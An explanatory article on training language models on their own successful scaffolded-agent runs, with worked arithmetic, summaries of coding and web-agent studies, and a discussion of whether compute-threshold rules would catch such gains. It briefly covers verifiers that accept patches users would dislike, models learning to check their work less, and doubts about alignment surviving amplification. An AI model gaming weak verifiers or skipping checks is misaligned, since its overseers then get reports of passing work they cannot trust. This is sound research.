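# Training AI models on the successful runs of scaffolded agents, and whether compute-based rules would notice

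## What does it mean to put an agent's work back into the model?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, usually billions of them. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the model practises predicting huge quantities of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. Post-training then uses much less data to fit the model to particular kinds of work. After that, the weights stay fixed. When somebody asks the finished model to plan a trip or write a function, the computer runs the request through the weights without changing them, which is called inference.

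An AI agent is a model together with software that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools and keeps notes between calls. That software is called the scaffold, or in some papers the harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, defines the scaffold as "every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output". This includes the standing instructions at the top of every call and the code that carries out the model's commands.

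Each run of an agent produces a long text record of commands, results and reasoning. Because language models learn from text, a developer can collect the records of successful runs and train the model on them, which puts some of what the scaffold added into the model's weights. This matters for law because some rules on advanced AI, including the European Union's, select models for scrutiny by the amount of computation used to train them. Training a model on its own saved runs may add very little to that amount.

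### One bug report

In an invented but typical case, a user of a Python library reports that a function for adding months to a date gives the wrong answer on 31 January. The library has a few hundred files and a test suite, which is a collection of small programs that check whether the code does what it should.

If the model gets only the report, it has one attempt to write a patch (a list of lines to delete and insert). It hasn't opened the file, so it relies on whatever in its training data resembled this library. The patch calls a helper function that was renamed two years ago, and the code crashes.

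The same model can also work inside a scaffold such as SWE-agent, which is widely used for programming and provides tools for viewing files, editing them and running commands. The model now outputs a command, such as one to open a file, and the scaffold carries it out and pastes the result into the model's next input. The model finds the function, writes a short script that reproduces the error, edits the code and runs the tests. Two tests fail, and the error messages go into the next input. The model edits the code again, the tests pass, and it submits the patch. The model's weights did not change during this process. The result improved because the scaffold called the model more times, each time with better information, which is what "amplification" means here.

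The choice of scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. Princeton researchers keep a leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. Its page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, an Anthropic model, lists scores of 42% and 33% in two of the Princeton team's own scaffolds. Its page on *Claude Code*, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, lists 78% for the same model. After correcting a few grading errors by hand, the team declared the benchmark solved.

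The verifier is whatever decides that a run succeeded. In the bug example it is the test suite. SWE-bench, the standard collection of such tasks, uses real issues from public code projects. According to *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), a run on SWE-bench succeeds only if the tests that failed before now pass and no test that passed before breaks. In mathematics a proof checker can do the same job, and where success is less clear-cut, developers use another model as judge. Verifiers can also be much less strict. Shen and colleagues ran no tests on their own training data and instead kept runs whose patch shared enough lines with a reference patch. At the scales they tried, the resulting models were just as good.

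The run's trajectory is its full record, from the bug report through every command and error message to the final patch. A coding agent's trajectory often exceeds 32,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The developer saves the trajectory and trains on it. For each action the model took, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make that action more likely in the same situation. A model learns almost nothing from one date bug, so developers train on many trajectories. Shen and colleagues needed about 8,000, at a cost of $1,300, to specialise a model to a single code base.

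When a similar report arrives, the trained model goes to the right file early, writes the reproducing script without searching around, and finishes in perhaps nine steps instead of twenty-five. It still needs a terminal to run the tests, so some scaffold remains, though it may be much simpler.

### Does the real thing look like the example?

Developers do train models in roughly this way. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's account of how it trained a family of models, describes agents making 16 attempts at each software issue inside a scaffold called OpenHands, with compilation errors and test results as the training signal. In *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026), the model first tries each task alone. The method then turns the failed attempts and the known answers into hints, and the model tries the failed tasks again with the hints in view. The successes from both passes become the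 training set. In *SCAFFOLD* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues ran five cycles of collecting successes and training on them for agents that operate websites.

A model trained on an agent's runs can learn to finish in fewer steps without getting better at the tasks. *Context Has a Price* (2026) reports on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the coding runs of a larger related model. After training, its runs were 9.7 turns shorter and cost 32% less, but it solved the same share of tasks. The trained model ran a script or a test an average of 1.83 times after its first edit, down from 4.19 before training, so a good part of the saving came from checking its work less. Shorter runs count as a gain in ability only if the success rate rises or holds up on harder tasks.

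In another experiment it did rise. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also used Qwen3.5-9B, on spreadsheet work, tasks across simulated apps, and a chemistry problem. With a minimal scaffold offering a single command-line tool, the model succeeded on 23.3% of tasks on average. A specialised scaffold for each domain raised that to 41.7%. After training, the model reached 44.3% with only the minimal scaffold, and it read and wrote 27% to 86% fewer tokens than it had with the specialised ones. That is close to an ideal version of the bug story. The one large difference is that a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed every step of the training runs and rewrote the poor ones.

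The argument depends on whose work the model learns from. Training a student model on a teacher's outputs is called distillation, and the teacher is usually a bigger model. This stronger-teacher training spreads existing ability to other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey with more than a hundred expert contributors, points out that it cannot directly advance the state of the art, since somebody must already have built the teacher. In own-run training, the teacher is the same model inside a scaffold. The scaffold makes the model work better than it does alone, and the bare model then learns to imitate that assisted performance. This doesn't require a better model to exist, so own-run training is the more interesting case for anyone worried about the frontier.

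Training cannot move everything a scaffold supplies into the model. *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026), which describes training a model to match its own scaffold-assisted behaviour, puts the limit at live access to the outside world. A model can learn the habit of breaking a problem into steps, checking its answer or, in the bug example, reproducing an error before touching the code, but training cannot give it the contents of a file that a colleague edited this morning.

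### Why regulators count training computation

Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations over a training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal overview, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and the number of operations a chip performs per second to the car's speed. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a figure used in European law, would take about 53,000 of those chips running for a week.

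A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Such thresholds appeal to regulators mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate the compute from the model's design and the amount of data before training starts, and has to do so anyway to book the chips. A rule can therefore require precautions, such as security for the weights, while they are still useful. After training, the total is easy to calculate, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computing took place without seeing the data or the design. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $70 million, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. These advantages matter mainly because training compute has been connected with what models can do. Researchers have found scaling laws, in which more training compute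 goes with smaller prediction errors, and smaller errors have tended to go with greater ability.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates only loosely with error, error with capability, and capability with risk. They would use it only as a first filter to decide which models should get a proper evaluation. They would also count only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually uses around 1% as much.

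That advice fits poorly with where progress now comes from. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Training on an agent's runs draws on both. The developer first uses generation compute to produce the runs, including the failed ones it discards. Physically, this is ordinary inference. The developer then uses update compute to change the weights, which looks like training by any definition. A regulator who counts only pre-training would miss both kinds of compute.

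### The worry

Much of the concern starts from estimates by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, including scaffolds and self-generated training data, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a technique makes a model trained with compute *C* perform as well as an unenhanced model trained with *C′*, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*. Most of the techniques had estimated gains above 5, and some above 20, while the fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates are rough because they come from other people's published results, not new experiments. They are also specific to each task, so a gain of 5 on one benchmark does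 not make a model as good overall as one trained with five times the compute.

A scaffold alone improves results only by using extra model calls and time on every task. Training the model on the runs replaces much of that repeated work with a single round of training. The process could then be repeated, because the improved model should produce better runs inside a scaffold than the original did. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) described this possibility for policy readers, with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero as its proof of concept. AlphaGo Zero used a search through possible moves to strengthen its network's play, trained the network to predict the result of the search, and repeated the cycle. Within three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go has a perfect verifier because the rules determine who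 has won, but most work has nothing like it. For language models, according to the essay, it is "not at all clear whether this would work".

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examined ways around compute thresholds: fine-tuning, distillation, enlarging an existing model and using more inference. It named scaffolding as another technique that needed study. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) described the whole field of compute governance as "a governance of training" while capability was moving to the stage of use.

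Put together, the worry is an argument in five steps, and it needs all of them.

1. Building a scaffold is ordinary software work. Any competent team can do it, it requires no giant cluster of chips, and regulators leave it alone.
2. Scaffolds produce training data. An agent that works under a verifier sorts its own runs into successes and failures, and the successes are ready to train on.
3. Training on that data is cheap. Shen and colleagues built a strong open coding agent for $2,000, or 40 days of work for a single chip, covering both the runs and the training, though they started from models that others had already paid to train.
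4. The gain stays in the weights. Take the scaffold away, or swap it for a plain one, and the model keeps most of the improvement.
5. So capability grows while the counted compute hardly moves. A model with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations behind it that spends a further 1% learning from its own runs has a total of 8.08 × 10<sup>24</sup>, still comfortably under a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, however much better it has become at the work.

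## How does the loop work, step by step?

Each round of the loop has seven steps. Below, *M* is the model, *A* the scaffold and *V* the verifier.

### One round

1. Choose tasks that *V* can check, such as bug reports that come with test suites.
2. Run *M* inside *A* several times on each task, with enough randomness in its word choice that the runs differ.
3. Score every run with *V*: 1 if it passes, 0 if it fails.
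4. Discard the runs that scored 0.
5. Rewrite the rest as training examples.
6. Update *M*'s weights so that the actions in those examples become more likely.
7. Put the updated model into *A* and start again, until the success rate stops rising.

Steps 2 to 6 together are called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the full loop on programming work. They turned 2,438 past changes to public Python projects into tasks, each with a working copy of the code and tests that check the result. This preparation, step 1 of the loop, took about 200 hours of human labour. To train the model on its own successful runs, they had it attempt 230 of the easier tasks 30 times each. They stopped after two rounds because further rounds added almost nothing.

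Easy tasks produce many successes and hard tasks produce few, so using every success in step 4 fills the training set mostly with things the model could already do. Pan and colleagues therefore kept at most two successes per task and preferred the runs with the fewest model calls.

He and colleagues extend step 5 for their website agents. Their scaffold includes a library of skills, which are short programs for recurring jobs such as searching for travel dates. Before training, they add the list of skills each run used to its record as a plan, so the model trains on both the plan and the actions. They also drop runs that relied on skills since deleted from the library, on average 3.6% of runs.

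Step 6 also varies. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early version of the loop for questions with known answers. It went back to the original model before each round of training to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of a small data set. The version by He and colleagues continues from the latest weights.

The same seven steps describe stronger-teacher training if a more capable model produces the runs in step 2 while step 6 still updates *M*.

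### What the update maximises

A run alternates between text that the model writes and text that comes back from its tools. Let *a<sub>t</sub>* be the model's action at step *t*, meaning its reasoning and its command. Let *h<sub>t</sub>* be everything in its input at that moment: the task, the earlier actions and the tool outputs so far. A model with weights θ gives the action a probability π<sub>θ</sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *h<sub>t</sub>*). Step 6 changes θ to make this sum as large as possible:

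Σ<sub>kept runs</sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *h<sub>t</sub>*)

The sum covers only actions, as in the objective that *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) sets out for web agents. The tool outputs stay in *h<sub>t</sub>*, where the model can read them, but training gives the model no credit for predicting them. Engineers call this masking. Without it, the model would also be trained to write test results itself, when it should run the tests and read the results.

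This procedure closely resembles reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Suppose the reward *R* is 1 for a run that passes and 0 for one that fails. The average reward is then the pass rate. To raise it, the textbook method (REINFORCE) moves the weights in the direction

average over runs of *R* × Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *h<sub>t</sub>*)

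where ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub> is the change in the weights that raises an action's log-probability fastest. Every failed run has *R* = 0 and drops out. Each successful run contributes exactly what it would contribute to fine-tuning. Zelikman and colleagues pointed this out for their own filter, and *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) works out the scale: if *N*<sub>+</sub> of *N* runs pass, the reinforcement-learning step is the fine-tuning step multiplied by *N*<sub>+</sub>/*N*. The direction is the same and only the length differs.

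The match is exact only while the model being updated is still the model that produced the runs. Once training has changed the model, reinforcement learning would collect new runs, whereas fine-tuning continues on the old ones. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short proof that fine-tuning on the old runs still raises a lower bound on the new model's pass rate. Let *u* be the new model's probability of producing a given run, divided by the old model's. The new model's pass rate equals the average of *R* × *u* over the old model's runs, provided the old model could have produced every run that the new one might. Since *u* ≥ 1 + log *u* for any positive *u*, replacing *u* with 1 + log *u* gives a quantity that can't exceed the pass rate. The only part of this quantity that training can change is the fine-tuning sum above. The bound equals the pass rate when the two models are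 identical and falls further below it as they diverge, which is a good reason to return to step 2 before long.

### A task the model solves one time in five

Suppose the model attempts 1,000 tasks of the same type. It has a 20% chance of solving each task on any try, the tries are independent, and the test never makes a mistake. With one try per task, the model solves about 200. With eight, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 17%, so it solves about 830. This gain comes entirely from amplification, which depends on having a test that recognises success.

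The eight tries at each of the 1,000 tasks make 8,000 runs. About 6,400 fail and are discarded. The remaining 1,600 are spread over 832 tasks, and the other 168 tasks contribute nothing to training. Keeping at most two successes per task leaves about 1,330 runs.

The trained model probably won't solve 83% of new tasks on its first try, because its improvement depends on why some runs succeeded and others failed. Suppose that in half of its runs the model reproduces the bug before editing any code, and that these runs succeed 35% of the time, while the others succeed 5% of the time. The average is 20%, as before, but 1,400 of the 1,600 successes begin by reproducing the bug. A model that copied this mixture on new tasks would reproduce the bug first in 87.5% of its runs and succeed in about 31% of them overall. A second round would raise its success rate to 34%. Further rounds could add only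 about one more percentage point, because reproducing the bug first is the only useful habit to learn and the model would already do it in nearly every run. If the successes had instead come from lucky guesses among five equally plausible fixes, the records would contain no pattern that carries over to new tasks, and the model would stay at 20%.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which introduced expert iteration, describes the gain from each round in terms of two quantities. The first is the gap between the model alone and the model with search, which limits how much a round can gain. The second is how much of that gap the training closes. In the example, the gap is 63 points, and the first round closes 11 of them.

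Real tasks aren't all equally hard, and this shrinks the gap considerably. Pan and colleagues' best coding agent solved 20.6% of a standard set of bug reports on one try. If every bug had been equally hard, it would have solved 84% within eight tries. It solved 37.8% within eight tries and 42.8% within sixteen, because it could fix some bugs almost every time and many others almost never. The runs that pass the filter show the same imbalance. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, had a small model answer each of 100 counting puzzles 192 times. Thirty-four were hard for the model, and these supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in the training set.

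The other generous assumption is that the test is perfect. If it wrongly passed one in twenty failed runs, 320 failures would join the 1,600 successes and make up a sixth of the training set. When a user brings a new problem, there is often no test at all. Pan and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most promising of eight attempts, and with it their agent solved 29.8% of problems, about halfway between its score with a single try and the 37.8% that a perfect judge would have reached. Training on the successes is attractive partly because the developer needs the test only while collecting the runs, so the user can do without it.

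### The whole search or the winning path

A successful run still contains mistakes. While fixing the date bug from the previous section, the agent broke two tests with its first edit and fixed them with its second. If the developer trains on the entire record, the model learns to make bad edits as well as recover from them. Cutting out the bad edit leaves a record in which the agent responds to an error that never appeared.

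JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* avoids the dilemma by leaving the mistake in the record and masking it, just as developers mask tool outputs. The bad edit remains as context for the later steps, but the model isn't trained to reproduce it. This also makes failed runs usable. In a manual check of 20 failed coding runs, at most 24% of the steps went in the wrong direction, and the rest were useful exploration or at least harmless. The usual filter had discarded about 61% of the runs in the data set they came from. A student model trained on 5,000 successful runs by a stronger teacher solved 30.9% of its test problems. Adding 5,000 failed runs lowered that to 28.5%, but adding them with the mistakes masked raised it to 32.2%. These differences are modest, though each figure averages seven repetitions. The method also needs another model to do part of the verifier's job by finding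 the mistakes, and that model can be wrong.

Pan and colleagues prefer short runs, which is a milder way to favour the winning path. But a run can be short because the model skipped a check and got lucky.

Board games allow a cleaner comparison because a search through possible moves records exactly how often it tried each one. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the move the search chose. They trained another to match the share of simulated games in which the search tried each move, so a move tried in 4,600 of 10,000 games counted for almost as much as one tried in 5,000. The two networks were about equally good at predicting the chosen move, but the second was stronger in play by about 50 Elo points, enough to win roughly 57% of games against the first. A network can learn from a near-tie that confusing the two moves does little harm, which it can't learn from a record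 of only the chosen move.

### With or without the scaffold's instructions

During a run, the model's input includes text from the scaffold, such as an instruction to reproduce an error before touching the code. The developer can leave that text in the training examples or delete it. If the instruction stays, training makes the model more likely to follow it, so the model gets better at working in that particular scaffold. If the developer deletes it, the model learns to reproduce errors without the instruction, which moves the scaffold's advice into the weights.

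Zelikman and colleagues edited hints out of their training data. Their loop stalled once the model had solved all the training questions it could, because it learned nothing from questions it never answered correctly. For those questions, they put the right answer in the prompt and asked for reasoning that led to it. Then they deleted the answer and trained on the reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. This brings harder questions into the training set, but it can cause problems with agents. If the hint named the faulty file, the edited record shows a model opening that file at once for no visible reason, and a model that imitates it may simply learn to guess.

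*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the help in the training prompts and removes it only for the final test. A second model reads the student's attempts and adds to its prompts strategies for whole classes of tasks and hints for individual tasks the student keeps failing. It revises this help as the student improves. Without the help at test time, the student still did better than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in all four areas tested, by 7.2 percentage points in a simulation of household tasks. With a fixed set of published skills in the prompts instead, the student scored 8.1 points below ordinary reinforcement learning. Apparently, a model can come to depend on advice, or be hindered by it, if the advice doesn't change as the model learns.

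### Fixed records, graded attempts or reinforcement learning

The simplest way to train a model is to have it imitate a fixed set of records. Even excellent records cover only the situations that their author got into. Once the model makes a mistake of its own, it may face a situation that appears nowhere in its training.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student make the attempt and a teacher grade each step against what the teacher would have done. The teacher may be a stronger model, or the same model given the scaffold's instructions. An older method called DAgger works on the same principle, and Anthony and colleagues used it for the board game Hex. They first trained a network on 100,000 positions labelled by a search. Then they had the network choose three more batches of 100,000 positions for the search to label. The network gained 120 Elo points and matched the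 search it was imitating, winning 87 of 162 games. Some of that gain may come from having four times as much data.

Reinforcement learning still uses the verifier but needs no teacher. The common method for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of runs for each task and compares each run with the group's average. If two runs out of eight pass, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the model also learns what to avoid. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. For a group of *G* runs with success rate *p*, Zhang and colleagues give the chance of getting both passes and failures as 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup> − *p<sup>G</sup>*. With eight runs, this is again 83% at a 20% success rate, but it falls to 57% at a 90% success rate. Tasks that the model has mastered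 therefore gradually stop influencing the training, whereas a plain filter keeps collecting successful runs from them.

Learning from failed runs is riskier than learning from successful ones, because training can lower the logarithm of a failed run's probability without limit but can raise a successful run's probability only to 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that this can ruin a model, and explains that dropping the failures, as rejection sampling does, keeps training stable.

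Chaudhry compared the two methods using the same puzzles and the same answer checker. On the 73 puzzles that the model sometimes solved, GRPO training led to 77.8% correct answers in the final test, against 66.9% for a single round of rejection sampling. The original model scored 67.3%, so the single round did not improve the score. Three rounds with fresh answers closed about 30% of the gap between the methods. The experiment used one small model, one type of puzzle and no tools, and the gap could well be different for agents.

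Another of Chaudhry's results fits the arithmetic of the one-in-five example. GRPO raised the success rate on a single random try from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. But with 64 tries per problem, the original model already solved 98% of a sample of 100 problems, and the trained models solved no more.

Developers often combine these methods. According to *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI agents that search for information and write reports, imitation commonly serves as a warm-up before reinforcement learning. If a model never succeeds, reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce. Training the model on a few thousand good records first can get it to succeed some of the time.

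### Where the loop came from

Anthony and colleagues wanted a program that could learn to play well without a strong player to imitate. They built their own expert for Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. They used the same cycle of search and imitation as AlphaGo Zero, in which each better network guides a better search. Their method has no equivalent of step 4 because the search supplies an improved move for every position, so no games need to be thrown away. The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, the latest champion program publicly available at the time.

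A team at DeepMind developed AlphaGo Zero independently. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) calls the program's search a "policy improvement operator" because it takes the network's move probabilities and returns better ones. The team wanted to surpass human play. Learning from records of human games may limit how well a program can play, and DeepMind (2017) advertised AlphaGo Zero as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

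However, the network never learned to play as well alone as it did with search. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Without search, the network played slightly worse than the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody knows how to write down one that captures what people care about. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an October 2017 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed adapting the loop to this problem. He would replace the Go search with some process that makes a system more capable while keeping it aligned, meaning that it still tries to do what its users want. Letting the system think for longer might be such a process. If each round preserved alignment, the system could become very powerful and remain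 aligned.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme by another writer, explains it with a personal assistant. A person first trains an assistant to imitate her. In the amplification step, she works with many copies of it, giving one the meeting schedule and another the household budget, and together they do better than she could alone. In the distillation step, a new assistant learns to reproduce the group's decisions quickly. She then works with copies of the new assistant. The scheme can succeed only if neither step introduces aims she doesn't share, and if some people can keep improving their results without limit by delegating.

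*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the mechanism. The model trains on questions and the group's final answers, but not on the breakdown into smaller questions, so it may find an entirely different route to the answer. The paper was motivated by jobs that no human can judge well, such as designing a transit system or making economic policy, but its experiments used five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program stood in for the human. The model learned almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. This showed that the loop can be stable without an outside reward, but the experiments did not test whether alignment survives.

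Readers of the 2017 essay doubted that it would. One considered safe distillation the hardest part of the plan, because an ordinary training step guarantees nothing about what the new model is trying to do. The same reader expected that a developer who restricted the training to make it safe would fall behind one who didn't. Another difficulty is that a system learning from its own deliberation lacks the external check that a clear winner provides in Go. Today's agent training does have external checks, such as test suites and answer keys. But a test suite accepts any patch that passes, including one the user would hate, so the loop as developers now run it does nothing to secure what Christiano wanted from it.

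Zelikman and colleagues brought the loop to language models in 2022. Models answered questions better when they first wrote out their reasoning, but paying people to write thousands of examples was expensive. So the researchers started with about ten examples, had the model write its own reasoning for thousands of questions, and kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. Today's coding loop works the same way, with a sequence of commands in place of the written reasoning and a test suite in place of the answer key.

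## How much does a model gain from its own scaffolded runs?

Small models can learn a lot from their own runs when the tasks are narrow. One model with 8 billion weights rose from 16% to 77% on simulated experiments with electrical circuits. On real software bugs, the best gains are between 19 and 28 percentage points, and one early attempt made the model worse. In most of these studies, the learner had outside help, usually from a larger model that wrote advice or small programs for it. Some studies also kept the scaffold in place for the final test, so their scores measure the model and the scaffold together.

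### Five rounds on websites

He et al. started their website agent from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that can read screenshots. Their main test was WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system. A program checks whether each task ended in the right state. Before the team trained it, the model solved between 8% and 17% of the tasks inside ordinary scaffolds. In each round, the agent attempted tasks, a second model turned groups of similar successes into reusable skills, and the agent trained on the successes. After five rounds it solved 42.7%, and the score was still rising when the team stopped for lack of computing time.

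The team also ran the loop with parts of the method missing:

| Version | WebArena success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 42.7% |
| Plain training on the same runs, with each skill call written out as clicks and typing | 38.6% |
| Skill library, but no weight updates | 34.7% |
| Weight updates, but no skill library | 30.4% |

Updating the weights therefore added 8 points to what the library achieved by itself. About half of this gain came from plain fine-tuning on the successful runs, and the rest came from including each run's list of skills in the training record and training the model to predict the next skill. When the team built the method up one part at a time, and added the weight updates before the step that removes duplicate skills, the updates added 5.6 points, so the gain depends somewhat on which other parts are in place.

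The finished agent still had its library during the test. On an average successful task, it called the main model about five times, and its skills made about twelve cheaper model calls to locate buttons and check results. He and colleagues did not test the agent without the library, so nobody knows how much of the 42.7% the model could achieve on its own.

The version without a library is closer to training a model only on its own runs, because no other model wrote anything for it. It scored 30.4%, which is 14 to 22 points above the untrained model, depending on which ordinary scaffold is the starting point. He and colleagues attribute its lower score to the agent solving fewer hard tasks without skills, which left it fewer hard successes to learn from. That is a good argument for using scaffolds in training, since a scaffold can produce training examples that the bare model would never reach.

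It is unclear how much of the WebArena gain would carry over to new tasks, because He and colleagues describe separate training and test sites only for another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. The agent may have practised on some of the WebArena tasks it later faced. On Online-Mind2Web, they trained on nine categories of website and tested on three others: jobs, travel and government services. The full method solved 43.5% of the test tasks, compared with 34.0% without weight updates and 18.1% for the best ordinary scaffold. The weight updates added 9.5 points on unfamiliar sites, slightly more than on WebArena, so memorised tasks probably don't explain most of the gain.

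The other model's contribution is harder to set aside. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the skills, and it is far more capable than the 7-billion-weight model that learned to use them. When the team replaced GPT-4o with an open model of 72 billion weights, WebArena success fell only to 40.8%. The method evidently does not need GPT-4o in particular, but a model ten times the learner's size is still a stronger teacher of a sort. A developer working with the best model in existence would have to let that model write its own skills, which He and colleagues left for future work.

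The agent reached 40.2% when another model, a weaker verifier, judged success in place of WebArena's checking program, a loss of 2.5 points. The loss may be small partly because the method creates a skill only when at least two successful runs support it and the skill works again on a further example, which catches some of the judge's mistakes.

### Removing the help before the test

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScaffold*, avoided both complications on most of their benchmarks. Their model, Qwen3-8B, wrote its own advice during training and had none during the test. Each task went through the following steps:

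1. The model attempts the task four times without help, and a verifier marks each attempt.
2. The same model reads the four marked attempts and writes four candidate pieces of advice, each with a procedure and a way to check the result.
3. The training software scores the candidates and picks the best one, provided its score is positive.
4. The model attempts the task four more times, with the chosen advice if there is any.
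5. Reinforcement learning updates the weights using all eight attempts. A separate reward trains the model to write advice that scores well.

The obvious way to score advice is to try it out, but this is slow and surprisingly unreliable. Zhong and colleagues found that two separate estimates from eight attempts each still disagreed 16% of the time on whether a piece of advice helped or hurt. They used the recorded attempts instead. For advice *s* and a recorded run τ, let *d*(*s*, τ) be the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to its own words in that run with the advice in view, minus the same average without it. When the four attempts include both successes and failures, the score is

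½ × (average *d* over the successes) − ½ × (average *d* over the failures)

Good advice makes the successful runs more likely and the failed ones less likely. The calculation needs no new attempts at the task.

The advice helped most on tasks the model had failed without it. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it raised the success rate by 21.1 points on tasks where all four unaided attempts had failed. It added 5.4 points on tasks with mixed results, while the success rate fell by 2.3 points on tasks where all four attempts had succeeded. The advice therefore provided a training signal on tasks where GRPO would otherwise have had none.

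Zhong and colleagues tested whether the advice had moved into the weights by taking training tasks on which it had helped early on and running later versions of the model on them without advice. Success had risen by 19.7 points on WebShop (a simulated online shop), 29.6 on ALFWorld, 65.0 on ScienceWorld (the source of the circuit experiments) and 16.6 on τ²-Bench (simulated customer service).

These figures are a poor measure of what the advice achieved. The researchers chose tasks that the model did worse on without help, which left unusual room for improvement, and some of the early failures may have been bad luck that would not recur in a second test. The model also continued to train on these tasks. Most importantly, the figures compare an early model with a later one, and ordinary reinforcement learning would have improved the model over the same period. Reinforcement learning without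 any advice raised success on ScienceWorld as a whole from 16.0% to 72.9%, which makes a rise of 65 points on selected tasks much less impressive. The WebShop result is also compatible with no gain, since its 95% interval runs from 0.0 to 39.5.

The fairer comparison uses whole test sets and a model that had ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After ordinary reinforcement learning | With self-written advice in training | Gain from the advice | Rise on selected training tasks |
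|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 16.1% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 8.6 | 19.7 |
| ALFWorld | 35.6% | 85.6% | 94.8% | 9.2 | 29.6 |
| ScienceWorld | 16.0% | 72.9% | 77.1% | 4.2 | 65.0 |
| τ²-Bench | 45.9% | 60.0% | 63.4% | 3.4 | 16.6 |

On this reading, the advice added 3 to 9 points. ALFWorld has 134 test tasks, so a gain of 9.2 points is about twelve more tasks completed. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which also trains the model on its own runs, raised scores much more on every benchmark. For τ²-Bench, the model had already been fine-tuned on another group's synthetic data, so its own runs account only for the improvement from 45.9%.

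Only part of the 3 to 9 points came from practising with advice. A variant that learned to write advice but never used it in its attempts scored 90.3% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on WebShop, about halfway between ordinary reinforcement learning and the full method. Apparently, a model gets better at a task partly by learning to explain what went right and wrong in its earlier runs.

The skills carry over unevenly to new kinds of task. The trained model solved 96.2% of ScienceWorld tasks of the two types it was trained on, but only 48.8% of related tasks, such as testing the conductivity of an unknown material, compared with 43.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On WebShop, performance fell much less between familiar and unfamiliar product categories, from 46.6% to 42.0%.

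### Can the model do without the help?

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PATS*, tested agents built on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, with and without the advice used in training. A separate model, whose weights never changed, maintained this advice as a set of short rules. It added rules for types of task that the learner usually failed, revised them as new mistakes appeared, and shortened the set once the learner succeeded reliably.

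After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the larger model solved 89.3% of ALFWorld tasks without the rules and 90.0% with them. The smaller one solved 80.7% without them and 79.1% with them. These differences are no larger than the normal variation between training runs, so the rules had become unnecessary by the end of training.

This doesn't happen automatically. Shi and colleagues also trained the smaller model with SkillRL, a method that normally keeps its skill library after training. That model solved 71.9% of ALFWorld tasks with the library and 47.4% without it. Zhong and colleagues found a similar drop for another method on WebShop, from 41.8% to 27.7%. A model that scores well with its scaffold can therefore be much weaker without it, and He and colleagues' 42.7% may also overstate what their model can do alone.

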